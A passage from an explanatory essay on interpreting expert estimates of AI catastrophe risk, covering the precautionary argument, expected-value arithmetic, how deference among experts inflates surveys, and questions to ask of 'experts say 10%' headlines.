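Advocates of precaution argue that this lack of evidence is a reason for restriction. An aircraft maker has to show that a design is safe before anyone may sell tickets, so ignorance counts against the maker. Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety saying that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe and that the company didn't know how to make it safe. Few passengers would wait for a better estimate before refusing to fly. Waiting could be worse with AI, because a catastrophe might be irreversible and the decisive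 evidence might not arrive until it happens.

Some precautions would be worthwhile even if the panel were badly wrong. Suppose the true chance of AI killing a million people within five years is 0.1 per cent, a hundredth of the threshold figure. The expected toll is still 1,000 deaths, and a safeguard that halved the risk would save 500 lives on average. At $10 million a life, a figure in the range regulators in rich countries have used, the safeguard would be worth up to $5 billion. That could pay for a lot of testing, but it wouldn't justify halting an industry that invests hundreds of billions. If the catastrophe were extinction, however, the same 0.1 per cent would mean more than eight million expected deaths, and much more drastic measures could be worth their cost. The case for precaution therefore still depends on rough probabilities and on what "catastrophe" means. Policymakers also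 have to count the dangers of restriction, which Narayanan and Kapoor think would make matters worse.

The panel's 10 per cent is an argument for making companies produce the kind of evidence that existing safety standards require. It does not show that AI has failed one of those standards. Governments can also act without an estimate of extinction risk. Hall (2026), in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, reports that security experts think incidents already on record call for tighter oversight, not panic. Rules based on those incidents would be useful even if every P(doom) estimate were wrong, though they might miss dangers that have not yet appeared.

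### Counting one opinion several times

*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that other researchers publicly agreed with the warning. "Reaffirm" can suggest that someone has checked the claim again. One of the supporters, Paul Christiano, wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Amodei, who later helped found Anthropic. Christiano may have excellent reasons for his view, but he and Anthropic's researchers did not reach their conclusions in isolation from each other.

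Cantrill warns that the number of frightened experts "becomes its own kind of evidence". He supposes that Coxon picked up his fears from somebody else, but this is a guess, and Coxon had spent three years inside AI companies. Gowers, however, describes a similar process in himself. He finds it hard to separate what he has read from what he has worked out, and expects that many others have had even the thoughts he worked out himself.

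Deference to a colleague can distort a survey, as an example with invented numbers shows. One researcher studies the risk and publishes an estimate of 20 per cent. Four colleagues would each say 4 per cent on their own evidence, but because they respect her, they answer 12 per cent, halfway between her estimate and their own.

| | First researcher | Each of the four colleagues | Average of all five |
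|---|---|---|---|
| Own evidence only | 20% | 4% | 7.2% |
| After the colleagues defer to her | 20% | 12% | 13.6% |
| After the colleagues also defer to the survey's average | 20% | 12.8% | 14.2% |

A survey taken after the colleagues defer would find that all five experts put the risk above 10 per cent, although only one has evidence pointing that way. If the colleagues then move their estimates halfway towards the published average, the next survey will show growing concern even though nobody has learned anything new about AI. Deference could hold estimates down in the same way among people who admire a sceptic.

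A reader can make the mistake worse by treating copied alarms as independent. In the earlier example, one skilled panel's alarm raised a reader's estimate from 5 to 14 per cent, and the panels that copied it added no evidence. Counting five such alarms as independent would raise the estimate to 93 per cent.

Each decision to defer to an expert may be reasonable. Alexander compares citing the 20 per cent estimate of Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, with citing climatologists on global warming. In both cases, the opinion points to arguments that convinced a knowledgeable person. But five people who point to the same arguments provide little more evidence than one. Climatologists also largely agree about global warming, whereas a reader who defers to Bengio has to explain why other AI researchers reject his estimate.

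Organisers can reduce the problem by asking each respondent for two figures, one based on their own assessment of the evidence and one that takes other people's views into account. They should combine only the first figure from each respondent. Gowers's experience suggests that respondents can't separate the two perfectly, so it also helps to ask whose arguments influenced them most.

### Questions for a headline that says "experts say 10%"

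1. **Ten per cent chance of what?** Hubinger meant the death of everyone, while the MIT panel's catastrophes included $100 billion in damage.
2. **By when, and on what assumption?** Chen's headline turned a decade into four years, and one ESPAI question assumed that machines would outperform people at every task.
3. **Whom did the organisers ask, and who replied?** Guests at a summit on existential risk had probably decided already that it deserved attention, and 85 per cent of the researchers invited to the ESPAI never took part.
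4. **Is it a mean, a median or one person's view?** The ESPAI's main extinction question had a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2.
5. **Would different wording have changed the answer?** Asking for "1 in X" instead of a percentage once lowered the median estimate of extinction 750,000-fold.
6. **Have these people been right about anything similar?** In the XPT, accuracy on short-range questions had almost no connection with estimates of long-term risk.
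7. **Did they reach their answers separately?** Five experts above 10 per cent may represent one person's evidence and four people's respect for it.
8. **What is the writer using the figure to prove?** A figure that refutes "nobody in AI is worried" may be far too weak to set a legal limit.
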